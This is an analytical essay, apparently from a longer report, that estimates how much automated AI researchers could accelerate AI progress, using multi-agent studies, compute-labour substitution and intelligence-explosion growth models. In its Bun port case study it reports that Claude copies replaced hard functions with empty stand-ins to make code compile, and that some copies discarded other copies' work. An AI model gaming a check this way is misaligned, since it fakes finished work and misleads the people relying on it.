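At 100 tokens the models barely reasoned at all, so the first row means little. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent did about as well as the debate and the ensemble did with 10,000. By 10,000 tokens the single agent had almost stopped improving, and its lead over them was tiny. Teams can therefore catch up if there are tokens to spare. These token counts are upper limits, however, and the models often used fewer.

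Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Y is the correct answer, C is everything the first agent knows, and M is the message it passes on. I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message made from C can't reveal more about the answer than C does, so an agent that reads only the message starts at a disadvantage.

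The inequality assumes an ideal reader. Current models reason poorly over long texts, so a summary can help them even though it contains less information. When Tran and Kiela replaced 30% of the tokens in the text with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly ahead. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single agent's lead without reversing it.

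How much a team of agents helps also depends on the task. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared 180 combinations of model, task and team structure. A team with a coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into separate enquiries. Every type of team did 39 to 70% worse than a single agent on a planning task in which each action changes what is possible next. According to Tran and Kiela, the same research found that the benefits of teams tend to shrink or reverse as the underlying model improves.

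*AgentRxiv* (2025) found a similar trade-off in automated research. Three laboratories of AI agents worked in parallel, each producing 40 papers. They reached given levels of accuracy sooner than a single laboratory did, but cost $280 in total compared with $92. Some of their work was redundant, so they made less progress per dollar.

### Mistakes that copies share

Tran and Kiela also report how often the single agent and the sequential team failed on the same questions, which gives a rough measure of shared mistakes. Both used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on 1,175 questions. The single agent missed 67% of them and the team missed 71%. Both failed on the same questions 61% of the time, compared with the roughly 48% expected if their failures had been unrelated.

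This greatly reduces the value of a second attempt. A perfect judge choosing between the two answers would have scored 39%, six percentage points better than the single agent. If the two systems' failures had been unrelated, it would have scored 52%. Some of the overlap must come from questions that are hard for any model. When both systems failed, they often pursued different wrong answers.

Different models make many of the same mistakes too. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On questions with four options, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies had built them.

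If 1,000 of the laboratory's copies agree that a research idea is hopeless, their agreement is much weaker evidence than 1,000 independent opinions would be. A shared mistake could steer the whole workforce away from a good idea, and adding more copies would not correct it. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

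### The Bun port

Copies lose much less to repeated work and mistakes when a job is easy to divide and check. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun. The original had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner, the supervising engineer, ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days in May 2026, with up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once.

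Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has an interest in the result. Willison (2026) provides some outside confirmation that the new version works. He searched Anthropic's Claude Code program and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which suggests that Bun's Rust version is already running on users' machines.

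The job was easy to divide because the old program already defined what each part of the new one had to do. A copy could translate one of the 1,448 files without inventing anything. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, which wrote them down for every later copy to follow. Other copies then recorded how the program used its memory, and Sumner tried the whole procedure on three files before starting on the rest.

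Checking was also unusually easy. Bun's tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions, and they made over a million checks. The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the workflow grouped by part of the program and divided among the copies. For each task, one copy made the changes, two looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the changed code and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught several serious memory errors that the compiler had missed.

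The copies still got in each other's way at first. Within two minutes of starting on the full set of files, some ran commands that hid or discarded other copies' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate working folders. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, Claude replaced difficult functions with empty stand-ins. A change to the reviewers' instructions stopped this within a few hours. Because the workers are identical, they can all make the same mistake, and a supervisor can correct them all at once.

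The copies added more than 750,000 lines of code in the first nine hours, but none of it worked yet. They needed over nine more days to make it compile, start and pass the tests on every type of computer. The program had to compile before it could start, and start before it could run its tests, so extra copies could speed up each stage but could not do the stages all at once.

Three engineers work roughly 690 days in a year. At most 64 copies ran for 11 days, or about 700 copy-days, so each copy did around one engineer's daily work every 24 hours. That is impressive because half the copies in each group were reviewing, but it rests on Sumner's estimate of the human time. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, or about a million for each day of an engineer's work. This is near the bottom of the laboratory's assumed range of 0.8 to 8 million, so the laboratory's higher count of workers is plausible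 for jobs like this one. At standard prices, the port cost about $165,000.

At least 19 new faults got past the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, Rust left an instruction out of the finished program because it was inside a check that runs only during development. Reviewers that use the same model as the writer may be especially likely to miss such errors, though human reviewers could have missed them too.

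Few research projects start with a finished version of the answer. A team looking for a better way to train models has no existing program to copy and no test suite for checking within minutes whether an idea is right. When writing the code for an experiment, the team's copies might lose as little to repeated work and mistakes as Sumner's did, but they might lose far more when deciding which experiment to run.

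### Training copies to cooperate or to differ

Most of these experiments used models that were trained mainly to work alone and given written instructions for dividing the work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that developers will replace such instructions with training. Models could learn by trial and error how many helpers to start, how to divide a task and what to tell each other, so they should waste less effort repeating each other's work.

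Existing AI systems already do somewhat better when several agents work together. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's multi-agent research tool did 90.2% better than a single agent on the company's own test, using 3.75 times as many tokens. If the score measured research output, λ would be about 0.49. That is consistent with 0.5, but one company's test of searching and summarising is weak evidence for a value meant to cover all of AI research.

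Developers might also make copies less alike. Trammell accepts that today's AI teams are much less varied than human ones, but expects this to change because artificial networks are far easier to alter than brains. Developers could train some copies on different material, or let each learn from its own work over a long period. The second method would need reliable continual learning, and a laboratory would have to give up some shared learning to get more variety.

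Even a modest increase in λ would be valuable. If better training raised it from 0.5 to 0.6, the laboratory's research output would rise from between 15 and 49 times its former level to between 27 and 107 times, with no additional chips.

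## Discounting for experiments, computing power and other waiting time

The laboratory's 15- to 49-fold gain in research output would hold only if its agents never had to wait. In practice, an agent with an idea for an experiment has to find free chips, run the experiment and see the result before it knows what to try next, and thinking faster doesn't shorten the run.

Amdahl's law gives a first estimate of what this waiting costs. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, made the argument in 1967 about programs that can use extra processors for only part of their work. It applies to any job in which some parts speed up and others don't:

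S = 1 / ( (1 − p) + p / s )

S is the speedup of the whole job, p is the share of the original time that speeds up, and s is the speedup of that share. If thinking and coding take up 30% of a project's time and become infinitely fast, the other 70% remains, so the project goes only 1.43 times as fast. If they take up 90%, the limit is 10 times as fast.

| Share of time that speeds up | That share goes 10 times faster | 50 times faster | Infinitely fast |
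|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 34 | 100 |

In the first two rows, it makes little difference whether a machine thinks ten or fifty times faster than a person. A forecaster who has only a vague idea of p therefore gains little from careful work on serial speed.

### Estimating the share that speeds up

The obvious way to estimate p is to record where the time went in finished projects, but few such records are public for AI research. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* draws on Epoch AI's interviews with researchers to describe the work as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, designing an experiment, running it and analysing the result. It raises the question of how long researchers spend on each stage and how long they wait for results, but reports finding very little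 published material on how leading laboratories work.

Timesheets alone would mismeasure waiting time. A researcher who spends a week's wait writing up something else records no waiting, even though the first project stood still. Conversely, if a run ends on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday, the weekend looks like waiting for the experiment, but it belongs in p because an agent would have read the result at once.

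The share also changes when people reorganise the work. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 30 spent thinking and coding and 70 spent waiting for a series of runs. Infinitely fast agents that follow the same plan finish in 70 days, which limits the speedup to 1.43 times. But they could also watch every run as it happens, which people had too little attention to do. If the agents stop half the runs a third of the way through because the outcome is already clear, the waiting falls to about 47 days and the project goes 2.1 times as fast.

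Reorganising can also make the waiting longer. If 240 times as many researchers send jobs to the same chips, the queue grows. Amdahl's law does not account for this because it treats the waiting time as fixed. Estimating progress in AI research requires a formula in which labour and chips can partly replace each other.

### Chips as an input to AI research

Inference Magazine argues that the leading laboratories are limited by computing power for experiments, not by a shortage of researchers. It quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that the programme would go "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research computing in 2024 for the final training runs of its models, and the other 90% for experiments, meaning training that didn't directly affect the weights of any public product.

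Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

Y = [ αC<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)L<sup>ρ</sup> ]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where σ = 1 / (1 − ρ)

Y is research output, C is computing power for experiments and L is labour. All three equal 1 at today's levels. The weight α sets how much computing power matters compared with labour, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two. At σ = 0, more of one input is useless without more of the other, as with left and right shoes.

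Under this formula, multiplying labour by 1,000 increases output about eightfold if computing power is fixed, α is 0.5 and σ is 0.8. At that σ, ρ is −0.25, and 1,000 to that power is 0.178. The average of 0.178 and 1 is 0.589, and raising this to the power of −4 gives 8.3.

| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
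| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise. The ceiling is proportional to the number of chips, so a laboratory that triples its chips triples its ceiling.

The result also depends on α. At σ = 1, the formula simplifies to C<sup>α</sup> × L<sup>1−α</sup>. The Gemini researcher guessed that ten times the chips would give five times the speed, which implies an α of 0.7. A thousandfold rise in labour would then increase output only 8 times, compared with 32 times if α is 0.5. The 0.7 figure comes from one person's offhand guess about one programme, but nobody has good evidence for 0.5 either.

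### Inferring σ from what companies buy

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate σ for AI research. They reasoned that a company trying to do its research as cheaply as possible will buy more of whichever input becomes relatively cheaper, and that the strength of this reaction reveals σ:

ln(C / H) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

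H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of computing power. If σ is 2, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of computing power should lead companies to use about 20% more computing power per employee. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024.

This gave an estimate of 2.58, which would mean that chips and researchers can easily substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu then changed the input to the number of experiments near the size of a leading model, which they calculated by dividing a company's research computing power by the computing power it used for training. The estimate dropped to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without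 more large experiments.

The two versions give different results because they treat the growth of models differently. Over the decade, the price of a single computer operation fell sharply compared with wages, and companies bought far more operations per employee, which suggests that computing power can substitute for labor. But leading models grew so quickly that an experiment close to their size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies didn't respond by hiring more people and running fewer such experiments, so in the second version labor and computing power appear unable to replace each other. Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn about large models from small ones.

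Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a source that puts the computing used for experiments at nine times that used for final training runs, though the two sources may separate research from training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed.

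The fixed ratio causes another problem for the second version. It puts computing power for training on both sides of the equation, so the estimate comes out near zero unless staff numbers happened to move with relative wages. The first version is sensitive to how chip prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different method, the estimate fell from 2.58, which implies no ceiling, to 0.89, which implies one.

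Both of them also worked on the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which says it isn't obvious what the formula for AI research looks like and proposes measuring directly how much research effort rises when AI systems improve. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* leaves the role of computing power for experiments to later work.

### Getting more from each experiment

Without good data on AI research, critics of fast-progress forecasts have borrowed values from other industries. One estimate of σ between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. In the Forethought research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson calculates that at this value AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does today, however many brilliant agents worked on it. He puts the usual range of economic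 estimates at the equivalent of about 0.45 to 0.87, which gives ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's pace.

He thinks these values are too low for AI, mainly because progress depends on the number of useful experiments, and better researchers can run more useful experiments on the same chips. They can test an idea on a smaller model and extrapolate, design one test that settles two questions, or make the code run faster. A more efficient training method also reduces the computing power needed for later experiments at the same level of ability. A washing machine factory has few comparable ways to get more out of its equipment.

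This means that C rises along with L in the formula. If the laboratory's agents doubled the number of useful experiments its chips can run, the overall gain in research output at σ = 0.8 would rise from 3.1–4.4 times to 4.9–7.2 times.

Davidson has other reasons for distrusting the manufacturing figures. They come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, which is a poor basis for predicting the effect of a thousandfold change. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers cleverer or faster at thinking. He cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee matched the company's best. The median answer was six times. Economists also tend to find higher values over longer periods, perhaps because firms need time to rearrange production around a newly plentiful input. Davidson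 suggests that fast-thinking agents could make these changes in days or weeks.

Some of these points show only that the usual figures are unreliable, so the true value could be lower or higher. The argument about better experiments does favour a higher value, but Whitfill and Wu's second version weakens it, because if only experiments near full size are informative, clever design on small models achieves little. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips, so researchers can now run fewer experiments near full size than ten years ago, but algorithms have kept improving.

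He settles on a range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, or σ between 0.83 and 1. Under his formula, multiplying labour by 1,000 multiplies output by about 10 at the bottom of that range and 32 at the top. That is a sizeable difference, though he says the exact value matters little until labour has grown far more than a thousandfold.

### A company with less time and fewer people

Greenblatt and Lifland imagine three companies in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a 2025 post for the AI Futures Project. NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company a few years from now. SlowCorp has much less time and fewer people, but has more chips, so its total computing power is the same. AutomatedCorp's staff think 50 times faster than people, which amounts to having 50 years to do a year's work.

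| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Like the median at a leading company | Mixed, after rapid hiring | All like the world's best 100 |
| Number of H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

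Most people would expect SlowCorp to do badly. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need a tenth of its year or less to match all of SlowCorp's progress. They argue that moving from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should help at least as much as moving from NormalCorp to SlowCorp hurts. AutomatedCorp would then progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is 20 times. Anyone who expects the move to SlowCorp to be crippling but the move to AutomatedCorp to make little difference has to explain why today's companies happen to be at the point where extra labour stops helping.

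The substitution formula offers an explanation. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for crowding by using parallel exponents of 0.7 for the step down and 0.3 for the step up. Leaving staff quality aside, SlowCorp then has about a 154th of NormalCorp's labour, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much. With α at 0.5, the results are:

| σ | SlowCorp's progress | AutomatedCorp's progress |
|---|---|---|
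| 0.5 | 78 times less than NormalCorp's | 2 times more |
| 0.8 | 26 times less | 6 times more |
| 1 | 12 times less | 13 times more |

The two steps are about equal only at σ = 1. At lower values, it is consistent to expect SlowCorp to fail and AutomatedCorp to gain only modestly. Greenblatt and Lifland anticipate this with the example of wheat, where a hundredth of the water ruins the crop but a hundred times the water hardly helps. They doubt that the wheat example applies to AI, because research computing grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012 and 2025 without chips or people becoming a hard limit.

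In the online discussion of *Slow corporations*, one participant replied that this growth was gradual, so research methods had time to adapt. SlowCorp would suddenly have 625,000 chips per researcher and no methods suited to that many. In a world that had always had that ratio, researchers would have automated much more of the testing, and training runs might finish in a day. Some of SlowCorp's trouble therefore comes from how sudden the change is, whereas AutomatedCorp's staff would have plenty of time to adapt.

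Another participant in the discussion pointed out that methods that look good on small models often fail on large ones, and guessed that companies test new ideas with at least a hundredth of the computing power of the final run. Someone else doubted that anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by experimenting on models the size of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, because models that small could not have learned to reason. Greenblatt answered that several older inventions, including the transformer design behind today's language models, still work at much larger sizes. He added that AutomatedCorp could also aim for a smaller final model and run many experiments close to its size, which he estimated would give up a bit over four years of algorithmic progress.

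The comparison helps people discover what they already believe about σ. It doesn't provide independent evidence for its value, because guessing that the two steps are equal is nearly the same as assuming that σ is 1.

### A value for the laboratory

The worked example uses σ = 0.8, with a range from 0.5 to 1. This is near the top of the usual economic estimates, because researchers can improve their experiments in ways a factory can't. It is slightly below Davidson's range, because the need for some large experiments seems real. The formula takes the 15- to 49-fold gain as its value for L and keeps computing power fixed:

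| σ | Research output, lower count of workers | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.9 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.8 | 3.1 times | 4.4 times |
| 1 | 3.9 times | 7.0 times |
| 2 | 6.1 times | 16 times |

After these discounts, the laboratory's 240 to 2,400 times the labour produces three to four times the research output. The tenfold uncertainty about the number of workers changes the result by a factor of only 1.4, so counting copies more precisely would add little. The calculation here applies the parallel exponent before combining labour with computing power. Whitfill and Wu apply it afterwards, which would give 2.5 to 3.1 times the output.

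These figures also assume that the agents run on extra chips. Inference Magazine argues that they would take chips away from experiments, and that if a digital researcher's ideas are no better than those of the best people, a company should run no copies at all. Under the formula, taking chips from experiments does reduce the gain, but the best number of copies is unlikely to be zero. Suppose the laboratory has 100,000 H100 equivalents for experiments and gives 48,000 of them to its agents. At σ = 0.8, output rises to 2.0 to 2.7 times its original level, which is more than a third lower than with extra chips. At σ = 0.5, output rises by only 1 to 3%, but running a tenth as many agents would raise it to 1.6 to 1.8 times the original level, so the laboratory would have to decide how many copies to run.

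### Waiting outside the computer

Experiments on living things, machines and materials take place in real time, and computing power can't directly speed them up. Human trials took up most of the development time of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine, one of the fastest medical projects on record. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. The first volunteers received a dose on 23 April, the large trial began on 27 July, and the companies announced its first result on 9 November. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the vaccine on 11 December.

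| Stage | Days |
|---|---|
| Design, laboratory and animal tests, preparation of doses | 103 |
| Early trials in people | 95 |
| Large trial, up to the first result | 105 |
| Application, review and authorisation | 32 |

Even if AI had completed the whole first stage instantly, including the animal tests, the project would have taken 232 days instead of 335. That is a speed-up of 1.44, almost the same as in the example where thinking and coding take up 30% of the time.

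Money and organisation could have shortened only part of the remaining time. Participants in the large trial received two doses three weeks apart, and the researchers counted infections only from a week after the second, so nobody could contribute evidence in under four weeks. The researchers then had to wait until enough people fell ill. The first result was based on 94 cases among some 43,000 participants, and recruiting more volunteers sooner would have shortened this second wait by producing those cases earlier.

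Rules caused some of the delay as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that the FDA's advisers met almost a month after the companies announced the result, and suggests that one reason may be a requirement to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. The companies didn't apply until 20 November, so the agency accounts for about three weeks of that month. A government can change the notice period, unlike the time an immune system takes to respond.

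Most drugs take many years to develop. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* concludes that the drugs approved by 2030 were already in development when the report came out in 2025. It predicts that the physical parts of scientific research will advance less than the digital parts, but adds that cheap digital research would give people a strong incentive to remove the physical delays.

Waiting for clinical trials limits what AI can do for medicine, but it has little effect on the pace of AI itself. That pace depends far more on chip factories and power supply, which determine how quickly C can grow. Genewein and colleagues expect the time needed to manufacture better chips to dampen any feedback from AI research to AI progress. If a new generation of chips took 18 months to design and another 18 months to manufacture, test and install, instant design would only double the pace. AI could also shorten the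 second 18 months, for example by finding faults in the factory sooner, but each improvement would need testing on real equipment.

Epoch AI projects that the electrical power needed by leading AI systems will grow about 2.1-fold a year, and expects companies to spread large jobs across several data centres so that no single site needs too much. This is another way to avoid a wait by reorganising work, because a company can use spare capacity wherever it finds some, although power plants still need to be built.

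How much this matters depends on the length of the forecast. Over a few months, a laboratory has roughly the chips it started with, so the table for fixed computing power applies. Over several years, computing power (C) can multiply many times, at a pace that depends on factories and construction crews.

### How far simulation can replace the wait

A good simulator turns a physical experiment into a computation, which more chips can speed up. Genewein and colleagues note that where such simulators exist, researchers can collect data as fast as their computing power allows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* therefore predicts the largest gains in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

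But researchers have to check a simulator against reality before relying on it, and they have the least data to check it with on questions nobody has studied yet. A program that predicts how a protein folds can draw on decades of laboratory measurements. No comparable record exists for how a new kind of drug affects a person over five years, so a simulator of those effects would need the trials it was supposed to replace.

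Simulation can still help researchers choose what to test. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, and simulation eliminates half of the failures before trials begin. The success rate rises to about one in 5.5, and the same trial budget yields almost twice as many successful drugs. Each one still spends as long in trials. The forecast number of treatments arriving each year could therefore rise substantially, while the forecast date of the first one hardly changes.

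Simulated experiments also need chips, so a laboratory that replaces physical tests with computed ones may end up waiting for chips instead. Davidson mentions an extreme alternative in which unlimited numbers of agents do a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning, so that experiments need no chips. But the agents themselves run on chips. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 uses at least 100 billion operations to write one token, so an agent doing arithmetic this way would use at least that many operations to replace a single one.

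## Calculating whether AI progress would keep accelerating

The laboratory's agents triple or quadruple its research output when they start work, which increases the pace of research only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if the better software this research produces speeds up the next round more than the growing difficulty of the problems slows it down.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good was certain that AI progress would keep accelerating. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make" and expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

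Chalmers (2010) points out in *The Singularity* that an intelligence explosion depends on the assumption that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent machines. In his example, a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine is still better than the one before, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. Good's reasoning therefore supports a sequence of improving machines, but whether that sequence becomes an explosion depends on the size of the improvements.

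### Solomonoff's series

Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, argued from speed in 1985. As Chalmers reports it, the argument starts from the familiar doubling of computing speed every two years. Suppose programs as able as human engineers take over the design of new processors and run on the processors they design. Each doubling still takes them two years of their own working time, but they now work faster, so it takes less time on the calendar. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months:

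2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10% more intelligent than the last, intelligence would pass every finite level within the same four years.

The series depends on three assumptions, and each fails to some degree. Speed cannot double forever because physics limits any computer, although Chalmers thinks those limits are far beyond human ability.

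Faster processors also don't speed up all the work. Suppose that 18 months of the first two years are spent on design and six on making and installing the new chips. Faster thinking halves the design time with each doubling but doesn't shorten the other six months, so the doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.25 months, and never less than six. This gives three doublings in a little over four years, instead of infinitely many.

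The remaining assumption is that every doubling takes the same amount of research. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists tested this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity was also falling in farming and medicine.

### The feedback model

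Current forecasts focus on software, where AI can help improve AI without new chip factories. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

The usual model is the growth equation from the discussion of crowding, divided by A so that it gives percentage growth:

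growth rate of A = θ × L<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>−β</sup>

A is now the level of software, measured by how much work a given set of chips can do with it. L is research labour, θ is a constant, and λ and β mean the same as before.

With human researchers, L has nothing to do with A. Once AI does all the research, better software lets the same chips run proportionally more researchers, so L equals K × A, where K is the computing power that runs them. Substituting this gives:

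growth rate of A = θ × K<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>λ−β</sup>

If K stays fixed, each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, while the harder problems divide it by 2<sup>β</sup>. Growth therefore accelerates when λ is larger than β, stays steady when they are equal, and slows down when β is larger. Solomonoff's argument is the special case in which λ is 1 and β is 0. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits the modern version to 2026 work by Tom Davidson and three economists, and notes that Solomonoff and the roboticist Hans Moravec had made the same substitution much earlier.

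Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, then λ − β is 0.1, and the next doubling takes 12 ÷ 2<sup>0.1</sup>, or 11.2 months. Each later doubling is also about 7% shorter than the one before. The infinite series of doubling times adds up to 12 ÷ (1 − 0.933), or about 179 months (15 years). If λ − β is −0.1 instead, each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last.

| λ − β | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten together | Whole series |
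|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12.9 months | 22 months | 13.9 years | no finite total |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | no finite total |
| 0.1 | 11.2 months | 6.4 months | 7.5 years | 15 years |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 17 hours | 2 years | 2 years |

This model covers only how many researchers, all of the same ability, the chips can run. Ord calls the result a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the agents could also work on making their successors smarter, and presumably would when that was more productive.

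### Acceleration without a sudden jump

In the row for 0.1, software is about a thousand times better after ten doublings, but it is improving only twice as fast as at the start. Over those seven and a half years, progress would seem steady, picking up a little each year. The curve doesn't turn steep until near the end. One year before the series ends, software would have doubled 39 times, to about 550 billion times its original efficiency. Almost any limit on software would have stopped the process before then.

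For the pace to increase tenfold, A has to rise by a factor of 10<sup>1/(λ−β)</sup>. Software must therefore become 10 times better if λ−β is 1, 100 times better if it is 0.5, and ten billion times better if it is 0.1. A forecaster who is confident that λ exceeds β, but unsure by how much, can say very little about how abrupt the change would be.

Growth can also be abrupt without becoming infinite. Improvements come in generations, because training, testing and installing a new system takes time. Ord shows that if every generation takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so capability never becomes infinite, however fast the steps grow. Chan and colleagues put current training runs at up to three months or more. Suppose each three-month generation adds the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to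 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 within a year. If the same rule is written as a continuous equation, the level reaches infinity after three months.

Infinite growth in a finite time requires each generation to take less time than the last, with that time approaching zero, and Ord thinks this highly unlikely. A company can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but some delay will remain, so the date on which a smooth mathematical model reaches infinity is not a useful forecast. A forecaster needs the mathematical model to estimate how far and how quickly software will improve before something stops it.

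### What past research implies about λ and β

Historical data usually give only the ratio λ/β, which is the steady growth in technology divided by the growth in research effort. After full automation, AI research would accelerate by itself only if this ratio is above 1.

The 18-fold increase in chip researchers isn't strong evidence against continued acceleration. Over four decades of doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about a millionfold, or 20 doublings. The number of researchers doubled only about four times, so λ/β is nearly 5. Chip research got much harder, but chips improved so quickly that a research workforce growing at the same rate would have more than made up for the difficulty. (This leaves out the rising cost of chip factories, which such a workforce couldn't have avoided.) For the whole economy, β is estimated at 3.1 when λ is 1, so the ratio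 is only 0.32. Research productivity fell in both cases, so settling the question also requires measuring how fast the technology improved in return.

In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this reasoning to AI in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and argued that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI can automate AI research. Their argument depends on that automation, because past software progress would not have sustained itself with a fixed human workforce. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for this point.

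Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill then estimated the ratio for three fields of AI research. Chan and colleagues report Ho and Whitfill's central estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if the ratio stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

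Calculating that timing requires more than the ratio of λ to β. A ratio of 1.5 could mean that λ is 1 and β is 0.67, a difference of 0.33, or that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.2, a difference of 0.1. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the whole series of doublings takes under five years in the first case and 15 in the second. Even with λ at 1, the same first doubling time means that raising the pace tenfold would take about eight years at a ratio of 1.2 and about three at 1.9. For that to happen in a year and a half, the first doubling would have to take only two to six months. This is possible, because automation would probably increase the pace immediately, but it is a further assumption.

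The ratio itself is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research effort. They assume that effort, which combines staff and computing power weighted by spending, has tripled each year. The result then depends on which estimate of algorithmic progress one picks from those they list:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | What it covers | Implied λ/β |
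|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Basic training, small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | Basic training, largest models | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Basic training, earlier estimate | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | All stages | 1.1 |
| 10 times | All stages, 2026 estimate | 2.1 |

Cunningham and colleagues use 3, which puts the ratio on the border. The first two rows point to a deeper problem. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster for large models than for small ones, so some of what researchers count as algorithmic progress may have occurred only because companies kept building larger models. That part of the progress could stop if the supply of chips stopped growing, and a ratio estimated from past data would then be too high for a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips.

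Growth in research effort is also hard to measure. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left this computing out because nobody outside the companies knows how large the share is. Including it would raise the estimated growth of research effort and lower the ratio, unless algorithmic progress has sped up too.

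### Testing for feedback before full automation

The condition that λ exceeds β applies only once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues, whose revised paper came out in September 2026, derive a test for a company where people and AI systems still work together. They multiply three quantities:

(λ/β) × (extra research effort from better AI) × (better AI from better algorithms) > 1

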